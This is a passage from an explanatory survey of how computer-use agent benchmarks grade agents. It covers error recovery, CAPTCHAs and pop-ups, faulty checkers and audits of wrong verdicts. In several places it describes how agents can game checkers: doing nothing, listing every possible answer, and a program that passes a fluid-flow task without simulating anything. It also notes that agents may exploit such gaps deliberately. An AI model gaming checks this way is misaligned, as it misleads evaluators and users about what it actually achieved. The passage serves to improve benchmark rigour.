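| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| All agents | 2,250 | 4.5% | 6.4% | 10.0% |

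Finding the error was a large part of the difficulty, but even the strongest agents usually failed after learning where it was. Unaided agents were best at fixing visible slips. Of the 48 recoveries that began immediately after the error, 33 involved slips such as a wrong click or a typing mistake, and none involved a faulty plan.

An agent can correct a mistake in one place and leave it in another. In one failed attempt, an agent that had to review subscription payments skipped seven real payment records and put invented charges in both a saved memo and a draft post. If it had corrected only the post, the memo would still have been wrong, and a checker that read only the post could have passed the attempt.

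Agents also recovered less often when more steps had passed since the error. Unaided agents recovered from 48 of 619 starting points immediately after the error, from 5 of 247 after 20 steps, and from none of 180 after 25. The agents kept only their latest 20 screenshots, so by 25 steps they could no longer see the original mistake. The numbers are too small to show whether recovery collapsed at this point, as Hu and colleagues describe, or declined steadily. Only 19 of the 180 starting points belonged to the three strongest agents, which had recovered from 3 of 30 at 20 steps.

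The low recovery rates apply to mistakes that are especially hard to fix. The benchmark includes only tasks that the agent failed three times, and it leaves out errors that the agent had already fixed. The grading is uncertain too. In a sample of 245 continued attempts, human reviewers and the model judge each passed 29, but only 22 attempts passed both.

When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries from other tasks, its unaided recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.33%. Training the same model on successful attempts without mistakes raised its ordinary success rate but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. A checker that rejects attempts because they contain a corrected mistake may therefore remove the examples that teach an agent to recover.

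### Should a recovered mistake cost anything?

Researchers disagree about this partly because they want scores to measure different things. Hu and colleagues score whether the agent eventually did the task, so they don't penalise a mistake it has repaired. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks whether the agent stayed within the user's permission. It examines every successful change in the trajectory, so the red-mug order would count as a violation even after the agent cancelled it.

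The model judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is also strict, and almost always fails an attempt with an unrequested side effect that matters, such as buying a warranty along with a product. A separate score for how well the agent worked falls only in proportion to how serious the effect is. The case is harder if the agent bought the warranty and then fully cancelled it, because the user no longer has to pay for it.

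There is a good argument for recording an agent's mistakes even when it recovers perfectly. Suppose an agent orders the wrong item in 100 of 1,000 attempts and cancels successfully in 90 of those. Its success rate is 99% in a shop that allows free cancellation, but the same behaviour would give 90% in a shop where orders are final. The final state only shows what happened in the test shop, so a record of the mistakes helps predict how the agent would do elsewhere.

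Whether a mistake can be reversed therefore matters. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) plants marked records in a database and uses their permanent loss as its main measure. A record counts as lost only if the database's own recovery procedure cannot restore it. The study also logs the damage before recovery and any destructive commands the agent issued, including those that failed. An agent that deletes a recoverable table thus does better on the main measure than one that permanently destroys a table, but the deletion is still logged.

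Visibility matters because people may read or act on a mistake, such as an email to the wrong customer, before the agent corrects it. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the share of runs with a violation falls from 15.2% to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace are counted. That rule may be too lenient, since colleagues inside the workspace can also read and act on a mistaken comment.

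A sensible pass-or-fail rule is to forgive a mistake if the agent reversed it before it cost money or affected anyone else. An agent that ordered a red mug by mistake and cancelled it for free before dispatch would pass. It would fail if the user had to pay a fee, or if a manager had already approved the wrong order and had to correct it. To apply this rule, the checker would need to read payments and messages as well as orders. Forgiven mistakes should still be counted separately, because users may want an agent that makes fewer of them.

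Scoring only the goal can also make a more careful agent look worse, because the score doesn't count the unauthorised changes the agent avoids. *Task Success Is Not Enough* used 115 tasks to test a policy of asking for confirmation. The policy cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models but lowered their goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

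## How do pop-ups and blocked pages spoil a verdict?

An agent can also go off course without making a mistake. After it puts the blue mug in the basket, a newsletter pop-up may cover the order button, or the shop may require it to prove that it is human. Both are blockers, things outside the task that stop or hide progress. A blocker can stop the agent from acting, disrupt the script that prepares the final state for grading, or change what the checker reads. Whether the checker, the task or the agent is at fault depends on where the blocker interferes and on whether a competent agent could have got past it.

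### When the agent cannot act

If a cookie banner covers a page and the agent never closes it, the failure is genuine, because people close such banners every day and users would want an agent to do the same. But *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to keep bots out, on their own. If a CAPTCHA blocks the agent and the site offers no other way to finish, the task is broken for that run. The checker correctly finds that there is no order, so this is not a false fail, but the result isn't evidence that the agent lacks skill.

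About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live internet data, by Epoch AI's count, which exposes them to pop-ups and blocked pages. XLANG Lab lists Google and shopping sites that blocked agents as bots, connections to the Steam game store that timed out, and NBA.com pages that were unavailable in some countries. The car-rental site Budget.com at first had no CAPTCHAs but later added them. A site may also block some internet addresses but not others, so a task that works in one laboratory can be broken in another.

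Some OSWorld task files therefore specify a proxy, which sends the agent's traffic through another address. Others specify a fixed address, because some sites treat a changing address as a sign of a bot. But OSWorld's user guide warns that the internet connection will fail if the proxy account runs out of money. XLANG Lab also had trouble with Google Drive, where it used to keep the tasks' starting files and reference files, because Google Drive temporarily blocked all downloads whenever there were too many.

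A blocker can produce a false pass when the task is impossible by design. An agent that gives up because the network is down gets the same credit as one that searched the menus and found that the feature does not exist.

### When setup and clean-up scripts press the wrong keys

Some of OSWorld's scripts operate the desktop by sending keystrokes, which work only if the right window is ready. XLANG Lab describes a task that asks the agent to copy a screenshot "to where my cursor is located" in a document. The setup script presses the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, some or all of the keystrokes have no effect and the cursor ends up on an earlier line. An agent that then inserts the screenshot at the cursor has followed the instruction, but a checker that expects the screenshot on line nine will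 fail it.

XLANG Lab reports that such timing problems spoiled the setup of multiple tasks and made scores depend on hardware. On some cloud machines, LibreOffice, the office suite that OSWorld uses, took a minute to open the first time.

The clean-up step has the same weakness. The evaluation company HUD keeps a copy of OSWorld's task files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In seven of the LibreOffice tasks in that copy, the clean-up script uses Ctrl+S to save a document in a Microsoft format. LibreOffice sometimes opens a dialog for users to confirm that they want to keep such a format, and none of the seven scripts includes a step to respond to it. If the dialog appeared, the edits would stay unsaved and the getter would copy the old file.

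It is not established whether this has ever happened in OSWorld. A user on a LibreOffice mailing list wrote in 2023 that the dialog appears only when someone chooses a non-LibreOffice format under "Save As", and that a setting controls it. If that holds for OSWorld's version, a plain Ctrl+S would not trigger the dialog, but behaviour may differ between versions and settings.

Other scripts in HUD's copy could fail in a similar way. One task asks the agent to change the name and email address in a website's settings file. Its clean-up script presses Ctrl+S without first choosing a window. Suppose the agent edits the file in VS Code, leaves it unsaved and then clicks on Chrome, which the setup script had opened. The keystroke goes to Chrome, so the checker reads the unedited file. For a photo task, the script opens the export window in the image editor GIMP, types a filename and presses Enter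 twice. This works with the windows the script's author expected, but an unexpected window would receive the same keystrokes.

A failure caused in this way is a false fail by the benchmark's own standard, because the script is there to make unsaved work count. The dialog appears after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot respond to it, though it could have saved the file itself. A false pass is possible but unusual, because the agent would have to save a correct file and then spoil it with an unsaved edit. If a dialog stopped the script from saving that edit, the checker would read the earlier, correct copy.

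For several tasks about Chrome's settings, a clean-up script restarts the browser before the checker reads the setting, so a pop-up on the last page doesn't affect the verdict.

### When the checker reads the wrong thing

Another task in HUD's copy asks for names similar to "Carl". The checker tests only whether the browser's active tab is at one exact address on the BabyCenter website. If an advertisement opened a new tab in front of the right page, the checker would read the advertisement's address and produce a false fail. If BabyCenter showed a CAPTCHA without changing the address, an agent that followed a search result to that page would get a false pass without seeing any names.

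Checkers that inspect the page itself can give wrong verdicts when its layout changes. In an OSWorld task that Epoch AI describes, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The checker looks for certain elements by their absolute XPaths, which give their exact positions in the page's code, such as the third block inside the second block. If TripAdvisor adds a block above them, the checker looks in the wrong place and rejects every attempt, including those that found the right hotel. A pop-up that inserted its own block could cause a false fail in the same way on a single attempt.

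XLANG Lab found that website changes had affected several other tasks. Apple changed the parameters in the address of its product comparison page, which affects any checker that compares addresses. Speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a CSV file, and a better checker would not help there because the agent can no longer complete the task.

A checker that visits a live site can be blocked too. In one OSWorld task, the agent saves a blog post as a PDF, and the checker's getter creates the reference file from the live page. The user guide calls for a proxy on this task because the site may ban the visitor's IP address. If the site admitted the agent but blocked the getter, the checker would compare a correct PDF with an error page.

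A pop-up can also cover the evidence in a screenshot. According to Akkil and colleagues, the developers of the web agent Wilbur graded it automatically from a single screenshot, while the developers of another, Convergence, used 15. With only one screenshot, a pop-up could cause a false fail by hiding a confirmation message, or a false pass by hiding an error message. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on several operating systems, avoids this in its macOS office tasks by reading the saved files, since the final screen may not show everything the task requires.

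### How much do blockers lower scores?

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, measured this by adding faults to existing benchmarks. Their tool is a proxy between the agent and the website that decrypts the traffic, delays or replaces chosen responses, and passes on the rest unchanged. Researchers can choose the type of fault and when it occurs, such as on the first visit to a page or at random, without changing the agent, the benchmark or the website's server.

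Kara and colleagues tested three benchmarks, each with a different agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They used 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL, which replicates sites such as Amazon and Uber, and 643 from WebVoyager, which uses 15 live websites. To simulate a network fault, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page. For a server fault, it returned error code 500. The researchers expected a capable agent to refresh the page, as a person would, and in some runs they told the agent to do so.

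| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network fault | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network fault, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server fault | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server fault, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

Many agents seem to have given up early. On WebArena, the average attempt fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 under network faults, and Kara and colleagues report that agents immediately declared tasks infeasible. WebVoyager's agent lost less to server faults because its developers had built it to go to Google after an error. It is unclear how much telling it to refresh after a server fault helped, because the paper's text gives a gain of 0.25% and its table shows 11 percentage points. All these agents are old, and newer ones may recover more often.

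The researchers tested pop-ups less thoroughly. They found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups that had a close button, but give no figures. Their main pop-up experiment used a malicious message on REAL that offered free bitcoin and led to a prank website. GPT-4o clicked the malicious pop-up's button in 109 of 112 tasks, Qwen2.5-VL in 97 and GPT-OSS in 110. Some agents then continued the task on the prank site, and one searched there for a laptop. The researchers counted clicks rather than successes in this experiment, so the results don't show how many attempts the pop-up spoiled.

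WAREX does not separate agents' errors from checkers' errors. It used the benchmarks' own grading methods, which were string and address matching for WebArena and model judges for the other two, without human review of the verdicts. The short attempts suggest that agents caused most of the drop, but two kinds of grading error may also have contributed. Faults could have affected any checker that fetched pages through the same proxy, and on WebArena, an agent that declares every task infeasible can pass the impossible ones. The 3.7% that still passed under network faults is only about 24 tasks, and the paper does not report how many were impossible.

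No one seems to have published a count of wrong verdicts caused by pop-ups. Researchers could produce one by injecting a known pop-up, having people judge each attempt from the stored records, and comparing their verdicts with the checker's. They could also run the checker over a separate connection without faults to see whether the pop-up affected the agent or the grading.

### Sealed replicas or live websites?

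Sealed replicas, such as WebArena's copies of websites, have no bot detection and keep the same layout. XLANG Lab concluded that benchmarks need more simulated sites for tasks that outside changes can affect. Replicas can still have technical faults. Kara and colleagues left out WebArena's map tasks because they could not set them up properly.

Replicas are less realistic than live sites. Akkil and colleagues point out that mock websites have few designs and few kinds of interaction, while saved copies of real sites limit where an agent can go. Live sites have complicated date pickers, endless scrolling, banners, pop-ups and content embedded from other sites, so an agent that scores well on a replica may never have had to handle something as common as a cookie banner.

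For most comparisons between agents, a replica with added blockers looks like the best compromise. Every agent can meet the same pop-up at the same point, and the checker can still read the shop's records. The replica includes only the blockers its designers thought of, so live tests remain useful for finding new ones. Live tests are less suitable for ranking agents that ran on different days or from different countries, since even cookie banners vary by region.

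### How Emergence WebVoyager handles blocked attempts

Benchmarks that stay on live sites need a rule for blocked attempts. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published evaluations on WebVoyager. Three counted an attempt as a failure if a CAPTCHA or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a visitor may send) blocked it. The other eight did not report how they counted blocked attempts.

Developers had also removed different tasks. OpenAI dropped 35 that it considered broken and warned that its results might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. The developers of Browser Use dropped 55 as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues found that many were difficult but possible. Browser Use scored 89% on the remaining 588 tasks. If all 55 had counted as failures, its score would have been about 81%.

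Emergence WebVoyager is a revised version with 535 tasks and three rules for such cases:

- A person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task needs.
- The agent may try again only if the failure clearly had an outside cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage.
- The agent gets no second try after its own errors in reasoning, action or navigation, or after a bug in its software.

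The agent must also finish on the website named in the instruction, so it fails if it responds to an error by finding the answer through Google, which the original WebVoyager allowed.

OpenAI's Operator agent scored 68.6% under these rules, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Blockers cannot explain the whole gap, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and had two people review each attempt.

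The rules make agents easier to compare, but someone still has to decide whether a failure clearly had an outside cause. A slow-loading page could count as an outage or as a test of whether the agent waits. Human help also hides the fact that outside the benchmark, the user would have to solve the CAPTCHA. If one agent triggers more CAPTCHAs than another because it clicks faster, the score won't reflect this.

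Publishing the number of blocked attempts would help, because the score depends on how evaluators treat them. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and is blocked by a CAPTCHA in the other 10. Its score is 60% if blocked attempts count as failures and 66.7% if the evaluators leave them out. If a person solves the CAPTCHAs and the agent then completes all 10 tasks, its score is 70%.

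## Why do checkers pass work that is wrong or was never done?

In OSWorld's zoom task, the user asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, but the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10%. An agent could zoom out that far by accident, since Epoch AI's reviewers found that a click on the zoom bar could shrink the sheet to almost any size.

A false pass happens when an agent produces a wrong result that the checker's author did not foresee, just as most false fails come from unforeseen correct results. The author may have left out a condition, set a threshold too loosely, tested for something that was already true before the agent started, or tested a stand-in for the result.

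### A condition left out

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited three benchmarks for simulated robots. One task is to shake a bottle, but the checker passes the attempt once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table, whether or not the robot shakes it. The mug checker has the same kind of gap, because it doesn't check whether the agent paid.

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult tasks that each have their own checker. In one task, the agent must build a job that copies business records from one system to another and reorganises them on the way. Zhang and colleagues found that the checker compares five total counts but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer".

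A small invented example shows why the totals are uninformative. Suppose the five counts are the numbers of transactions, customers, products, shops and rejected rows.

| Transaction | Correct customer | Customer in the faulty attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Unknown |
| 2 | Ana | Unknown |
| 3 | Ben | Unknown |
| 4 | Cho | Unknown |

The faulty attempt still loads four transactions and the right list of customers, so all five counts match. Each transaction could go to Ana, Ben, Cho or "unknown", which makes $4^4 = 256$ possible assignments. Only one is correct, but the checker accepts all 256. The getter $g$ returns the same five numbers for every assignment, so comparing those numbers more strictly cannot catch the error.

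Counting transactions per customer would catch the faulty attempt, because Ana should have two and has none. But it would still accept any attempt that gives Ana two transactions, Ben one and Cho one. Eleven of the 12 ways to do that are wrong. To accept only the correct assignment, the checker has to compare the customer on each transaction.

Totals are a sensible test for lost or duplicated rows, which may be what the author had in mind, but they don't reliably show whether the agent matched records to customers. An agent whose matching code never finds a match could plausibly produce this same result.

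Another checker in Agents' Last Exam grades an analysis of which genes behave differently between two groups. It checks only the genes that really differ, so an agent isn't penalized for also reporting genes that don't.

### A threshold that is too loose

Some thresholds are loose because whoever wrote the check chose the wrong kind of tolerance. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked agents to write engineering software, including a program that turns hardware designs into circuits. Their checker tried to prove that each circuit behaved like its design, but three of its criteria required success on only 90% of cases. 90% of 13 designs is 11.7, so 12 successes earned full marks even when the checker had found an input on which the thirteenth circuit gave the wrong output.

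A percentage tolerance suits measurements that are never exact, such as a simulated voltage, but it makes less sense when a single failure proves the program is wrong.

### A goal that is already met at the start

A checker that compares the final state with a target will pass an agent that does nothing if the starting state already matches. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, were intentionally unsolvable, and that success on them meant leaving the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing would therefore have scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than a working agent that solved a third of them.

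*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later ran an empty attempt through the official scorer and found that it passed 5 of 115 retail tasks. Those tasks required no database change and no particular information in the agent's reply. The scorer did work when there was something to compare, rejecting an otherwise correct attempt after the researchers corrupted one database change.

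An agent should often leave the database unchanged, for example when a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid. But it should also answer the customer, and comparing databases doesn't check that. WebArena had a similar gap in its impossible tasks, where the model that compares answers treated an empty reply as a report that the task could not be done.

### A stand-in for the result

Checkers sometimes test for a signal that usually accompanies success because the signal is easier to check than the result. Song and colleagues tested a task in which a robot must place an object on a stand. The checker requires that the object be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the gripper has been commanded to open. The researchers had the robot hold a computer mouse above the stand and sent the command. The checker reported success at the next step of the simulation, while the mouse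 was still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand.

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites, also had a checker that could pass failed attacks. One attack makes a database pause when a guess about its contents is right, so the attacker can learn from the delay. The checker searched the database log for the `SLEEP` command that causes the pause. But the command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* estimates that this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

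A checker in Agents' Last Exam grades a study of patients' survival by searching the analysis script for five text patterns, without running the script. One line of code that never runs can satisfy all five. The checker passed a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers.

The stand-in can also be the agent's own report. Liu and colleagues asked agents to write a program that simulates fluid flow without fluid appearing or vanishing. To check this requirement, the checker used a number reported by the agent's program instead of calculating it from the simulated flow. A 134-line program passed every check without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification and always reported zero for that number. The same researchers avoided this problem in a circuit-layout task, where they recalculated the reported wire length from the layout.

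Agents can also exploit gaps like these deliberately, and training that rewards passing attempts can encourage them to do so.

### Testing checkers with attempts known to be wrong

Zhang and colleagues added the harmless extra steps to τ²-bench solutions as part of a wider audit of official checkers, which they carried out while developing a system that writes new checkers. They built attempts they already knew were right or wrong, ran them through the official checkers and looked for wrong verdicts.

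If a benchmark supplies its reference solution as a list of actions or a code patch, a program can derive the test attempts from it. For the mug task, they might look like this:

| Test attempt | How to build it | Mug example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Use the benchmark's own solution | Order one blue mug to the office | Pass |
| No-op | Do nothing | Place no order | Fail |
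| Near-miss | Remove one step or change one value slightly | Order two blue mugs | Fail |
| Equivalent | Add a harmless step | Read the delivery page, then order | Pass |

For other benchmarks, which supply a script that produces the right files, Zhang and colleagues ran the script, cut it short, or ran nothing. They also damaged the correct output in standard ways, such as multiplying the first number by 1.1, deleting a record or changing "at least" to "more than" in a program. For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read each checker's code and wrote attempts aimed at the points where the verdict should change.

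The audit needed safeguards because a test attempt can be faulty too. The researchers excluded a task if its reference solution failed in their setup, because no other result on that task would then be informative. When a verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided whether the attempt or the checker was wrong. On τ²-bench and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the researchers also deleted one check at a time from each checker to confirm that at least one test attempt revealed the missing check.

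| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults confirmed by running an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 24 pass the no-op on the database comparison; 33 others accept a near-miss |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 give full marks to an incomplete patch |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 6 accept damaged output that breaks a requirement |
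| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept damaged output that breaks a requirement |

On τ²-bench, the no-op, an agent that does nothing, passes the database comparison on 24 tasks. All are airline tasks whose reference solutions change nothing in the database. One of their checkers also looks for required information in the agent's messages, but the other 23 give the no-op full marks. Another 33 tasks reject the no-op but accept some near-misses, in which an agent skips a required step or gets one value slightly wrong. On average, their checkers catch only 53% of near-misses. The checkers of the remaining 89 tasks gave the right verdict on every test attempt.

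For Agents' Last Exam, the model read about 43,000 lines of checker code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. The researchers could write counterexamples for 70 of these. The counterexamples confirmed 36 faults and refuted two. One failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup. The 36 confirmed faults affect 27 of the 82 tasks. If the unconfirmed faults were all real, 62 tasks would be affected.

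The 27 tasks include both false passes and false failures, and the paper doesn't say how many are false passes. Of the 158 suspected faults, 91 make the checker too lenient, 19 leave out a required check, and 29 make it too strict. The others cause crashes or inconsistent results. Most of the confirmed faults therefore probably let wrong work pass too.

DeepSWE uses checks written by hand to pass any program with the requested behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official checkers in the audit. To test them, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the correct patch and graded what was left. On 36 tasks, at least one of these shortened patches still earned full marks. Removing single lines instead gave full marks on 50 tasks, but the researchers did not count that result because on at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation.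 They treat every patch with a missing block as incomplete, though some of those blocks could also contain only comments or documentation.

The results from Terminal-Bench show why a person has to review such cases. Its tests accepted 44 of the 133 attempts that the researchers had cut short or damaged. On inspection, ten of the 44 were false passes and the other 34 still met every requirement, in some cases because the missing part of the script only printed a message.

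All these figures count checkers with a gap, but agents may rarely do anything that triggers one. To test this for robots, Song and colleagues repaired the faulty checkers, then used both the original and repaired versions to grade the same runs from existing robot-control models. The two versions disagreed on up to 9.1% of a model's runs, so at least some of the gaps they found affect grades in practice.

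A checker can pass this kind of audit and still accept wrong work. On SWE-bench Verified, the official tests consistently rejected both the empty patch and the patch with a missing line on 138 of 140 tasks. But those two patches don't cover every way a patch can be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which the tests for 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks accepted wrong patches.

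### Why false passes stay hidden

Benchmark authors usually test a checker on a solution they know is correct. RoboTwin 2.0, a robot benchmark, keeps a test scene only if its scripted expert passes the checker there. Such a test catches checkers that reject the expected solution, but it can't reveal false passes, so a checker consisting only of `return 1` would pass it every time.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, also suggest a psychological reason, which they call solution fixation. Task writers have their own solution in mind and assume its choices are obvious, so they leave gaps in both the instruction and the checks. The researchers did not test this idea directly, but it fits the faults they found in a scientific benchmark that experts had already reviewed several times.

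Once a benchmark is public, surprising failures get more scrutiny than successes. A developer has good reason to read the record when an agent fails a task it should be able to do, but much less reason when it passes. Researchers often focus on failures too. Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts, all of them failures, and note that they therefore cannot estimate how many successes were false. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used two models to look for faulty τ-bench airline tasks, but showed them only failed runs and let them attribute only failures to the benchmark.

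Severity ratings can have the same slant. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, look for checkers that accept trivially wrong work, among other faults. But their most serious rating is for faults that make a task unsolvable, and a checker that accepts everything makes a task very easy to solve.

Liu and colleagues recorded 28 faults in their checkers, of which 24 were false fails and two were false passes. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. Several clues changed their minds. For example, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which turned out to rely on a scale factor missing from the specification. A false pass is harder to notice because it gives no such clues. The fluid-flow task had looked like a success until the researchers discovered the fault,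 and they then withdrew a claim about what the models had achieved.

Audits that deliberately build wrong attempts yield a different balance of false passes and false fails. Song and colleagues confirmed 40 faults that cause false passes and 21 that cause false fails. The search method probably explains part of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results, but the benchmarks differ too. With the same method, Song and colleagues found 17 false-pass faults and one false-fail fault in RoboCasa365, but three false-pass faults and nine false-fail faults in RoboDojo.

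Authors can look for false passes before release. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated organisation, includes about seven deliberately wrong attempts per task, and each must fail the checks written to catch it. Overall, 92.8% of the checks reject at least one wrong attempt. The other 7.2% reject none, so these tests don't show that those checks can reject anything. Running a no-op, which leaves the starting files untouched, takes even less work. Liu and colleagues did this on every task to confirm that the files failed.

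### Does accepting more correct work mean accepting more wrong work?

Loosening a check to prevent false fails often causes false passes. WebArena's national park question, whose answer is Acadia, is an example. The table compares three rules on five invented replies. The third rule also rejects a reply that names any other national park.

| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Contains "Acadia National Park" | Contains it and names no other park |
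|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acadia National Park" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The closest is Acadia National Park." | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Acadia National Park or Shenandoah National Park" | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "It is not Acadia National Park." | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Acadia National Park, which is closer than Shenandoah National Park" | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A containing match accepts four replies that an exact match rejects, two correct and two wrong. An agent can pass a containing match by listing every possible answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that printing the entire database would pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks.

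The third rule resembles the one in *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents. *LoWAgent* accepts an answer if it contains an expected value and none of the alternatives the task's author excluded. This catches an agent that hedges between two parks, but not one that names the expected park only to deny that it is the answer. It also rejects a correct answer that mentions an excluded park for comparison.

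Ideally, every correct attempt meets the second condition and many wrong ones do not. Let $A$ be the set of attempts that the loose check accepts, $S$ the correct attempts, and $B$ the attempts that meet the second condition. The new checker accepts $A \cap B$. It loses no correct attempt if every attempt in both $S$ and $A$ is also in $B$, and it rejects every wrong attempt in $A$ that is outside $B$.

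The check for the zoom task could have included a minimum. No reasonable user wants 10%, so requiring at least 50% as well as less than 260% would exclude the absurd results without rejecting useful ones. Raising the minimum to 200% would enforce "a little bit" more faithfully, but it would also fail an agent that chose 150%, which some users would be happy with. Because the instruction does not specify a limit, a stricter minimum can exclude more wrong results only by risking the rejection of acceptable ones.

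In a shopping task from *EgoUseBench* (2026), the checker ignores the order of items in the basket and accepts any combination of registered package sizes that adds up to the requested amount. The basket must otherwise match one of several verified goals exactly, so an agent that adds extra items fails.

Checkers that measure the result directly can wrongly pass and wrongly fail fewer runs. In RoboTwin 2.0, checkers that read the gripper's command pass runs in which the robot is still holding the object. They also fail completed grasps when the command stops just short of a threshold. No threshold fixes both errors, because the command does not show whether the fingers are holding anything. Song and colleagues had the checkers measure the force between the gripper and the object instead, and the repaired checkers still accepted all 1,233 expert runs tested.

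## How often are the verdicts wrong, and do the errors change rankings?

Measuring how often a checker errs requires judging the same work another way, usually by having people study the record of each attempt. For web and desktop benchmarks, some auditors judged every attempt in a set, others judged only the recorded failures, and others inspected the tasks rather than a set of attempts, so their percentages have different denominators even though they look similar.

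### Grading every attempt twice

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench from 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks in five web benchmarks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, models from 2024 and early 2025 that are far weaker than current ones. Six researchers who work on web agents read the screenshots, actions and stated reasons, then decided whether each attempt had achieved its goal, settling disagreements by discussion. A second expert also labelled GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

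The checkers' precision of 83.8% and recall of 55.9% are consistent with the 1,106 attempts in the dataset's test portion. Working back from the published rates gives the counts below. VisualWebArena is a version of WebArena whose tasks involve images, and AssistantBench consists of questions that the agent answers by searching the live web.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Correct, by the experts | Passed by the checkers | False passes | False fails | Recall |
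|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 81 | 17 | 55 | 53.8% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 54 | 8 | 33 | 58.2% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 34 | 0 | 3 | 91.9% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 24 | 4 | 32 | 38.5% |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12.5% |
| All | 1,106 | 295 | 197 | 32 | 130 | 55.9% |

WorkArena's checkers, which query business records, did best. Recall was much lower on WorkArena++, which uses the same platform for longer tasks. This may be because longer tasks leave more choices open, giving a correct attempt more chances to differ from what the checker expects, but Lù and colleagues did not test that explanation.

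The experts judged 26.7% of all attempts correct, while the checkers passed 17.8%. The ratio between these rates follows from precision and recall. If $S$ is again the set of correct attempts and $A$ the set of accepted ones, the number in both is recall times $|S|$ and also precision times $|A|$, so

$$\frac{\text{reported success rate}}{\text{true success rate}} = \frac{|A|}{|S|} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{0.559}{0.838} \approx 0.67.$$

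At this ratio, an agent that completes 30% of its tasks gets a reported score of 20%. But dividing a reported score by 0.67 would not reliably correct it, because the ratio differs between benchmarks and agents. The two kinds of error also offset each other in a score. On AssistantBench, the checkers passed four attempts and the experts passed eight, but only one attempt was passed by both.

Cui and colleagues studied a stronger agent on a desktop. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified. The researchers reviewed every attempt that the checkers had passed and found no false passes. Two reviewers then judged the failures. One identified 37 false fails and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. The count of 34 is cautious because both reviewers had to agree to overturn a failure.

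The paper doesn't state how many failures there were, but the agent's official success rate of 55.9% implies about 159, so roughly 21% of the failure verdicts were wrong. Counting the 34 wrongly failed runs as successes raises the agent's success rate to about 65% and puts the checkers' recall at about 86%. None of the roughly 200 passes was found to be false, but a true false-pass rate of up to about 1.5% would still be compatible with that result.

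A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had an official success rate of 22.4%. Cui and colleagues don't report how many of its roughly 280 failures were false fails, but their accuracy figures for different model judges imply between 21 and 30, or 7% to 11%. This estimate is rough because the figures should all imply the same number but don't.

### How many recorded failures are wrong?

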